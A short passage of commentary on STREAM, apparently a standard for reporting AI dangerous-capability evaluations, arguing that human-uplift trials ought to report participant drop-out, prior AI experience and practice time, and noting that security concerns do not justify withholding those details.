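Security concerns can explain some omissions, since the details of a dangerous task could help an attacker. In these cases, STREAM recommends that developers show the sensitive material to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement. But there is no obvious security reason to withhold how many people started and finished the study, how much they had used AI before, or how long they worked.

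STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could follow it perfectly and still run a poor trial. Its main checklist also omits drop-out and participants' experience with AI. For human trials, it should include how many people started and finished in each group, why people left, how many hours of practice participants had with the AI before the test, and how the analysis treated anyone who didn't finish.
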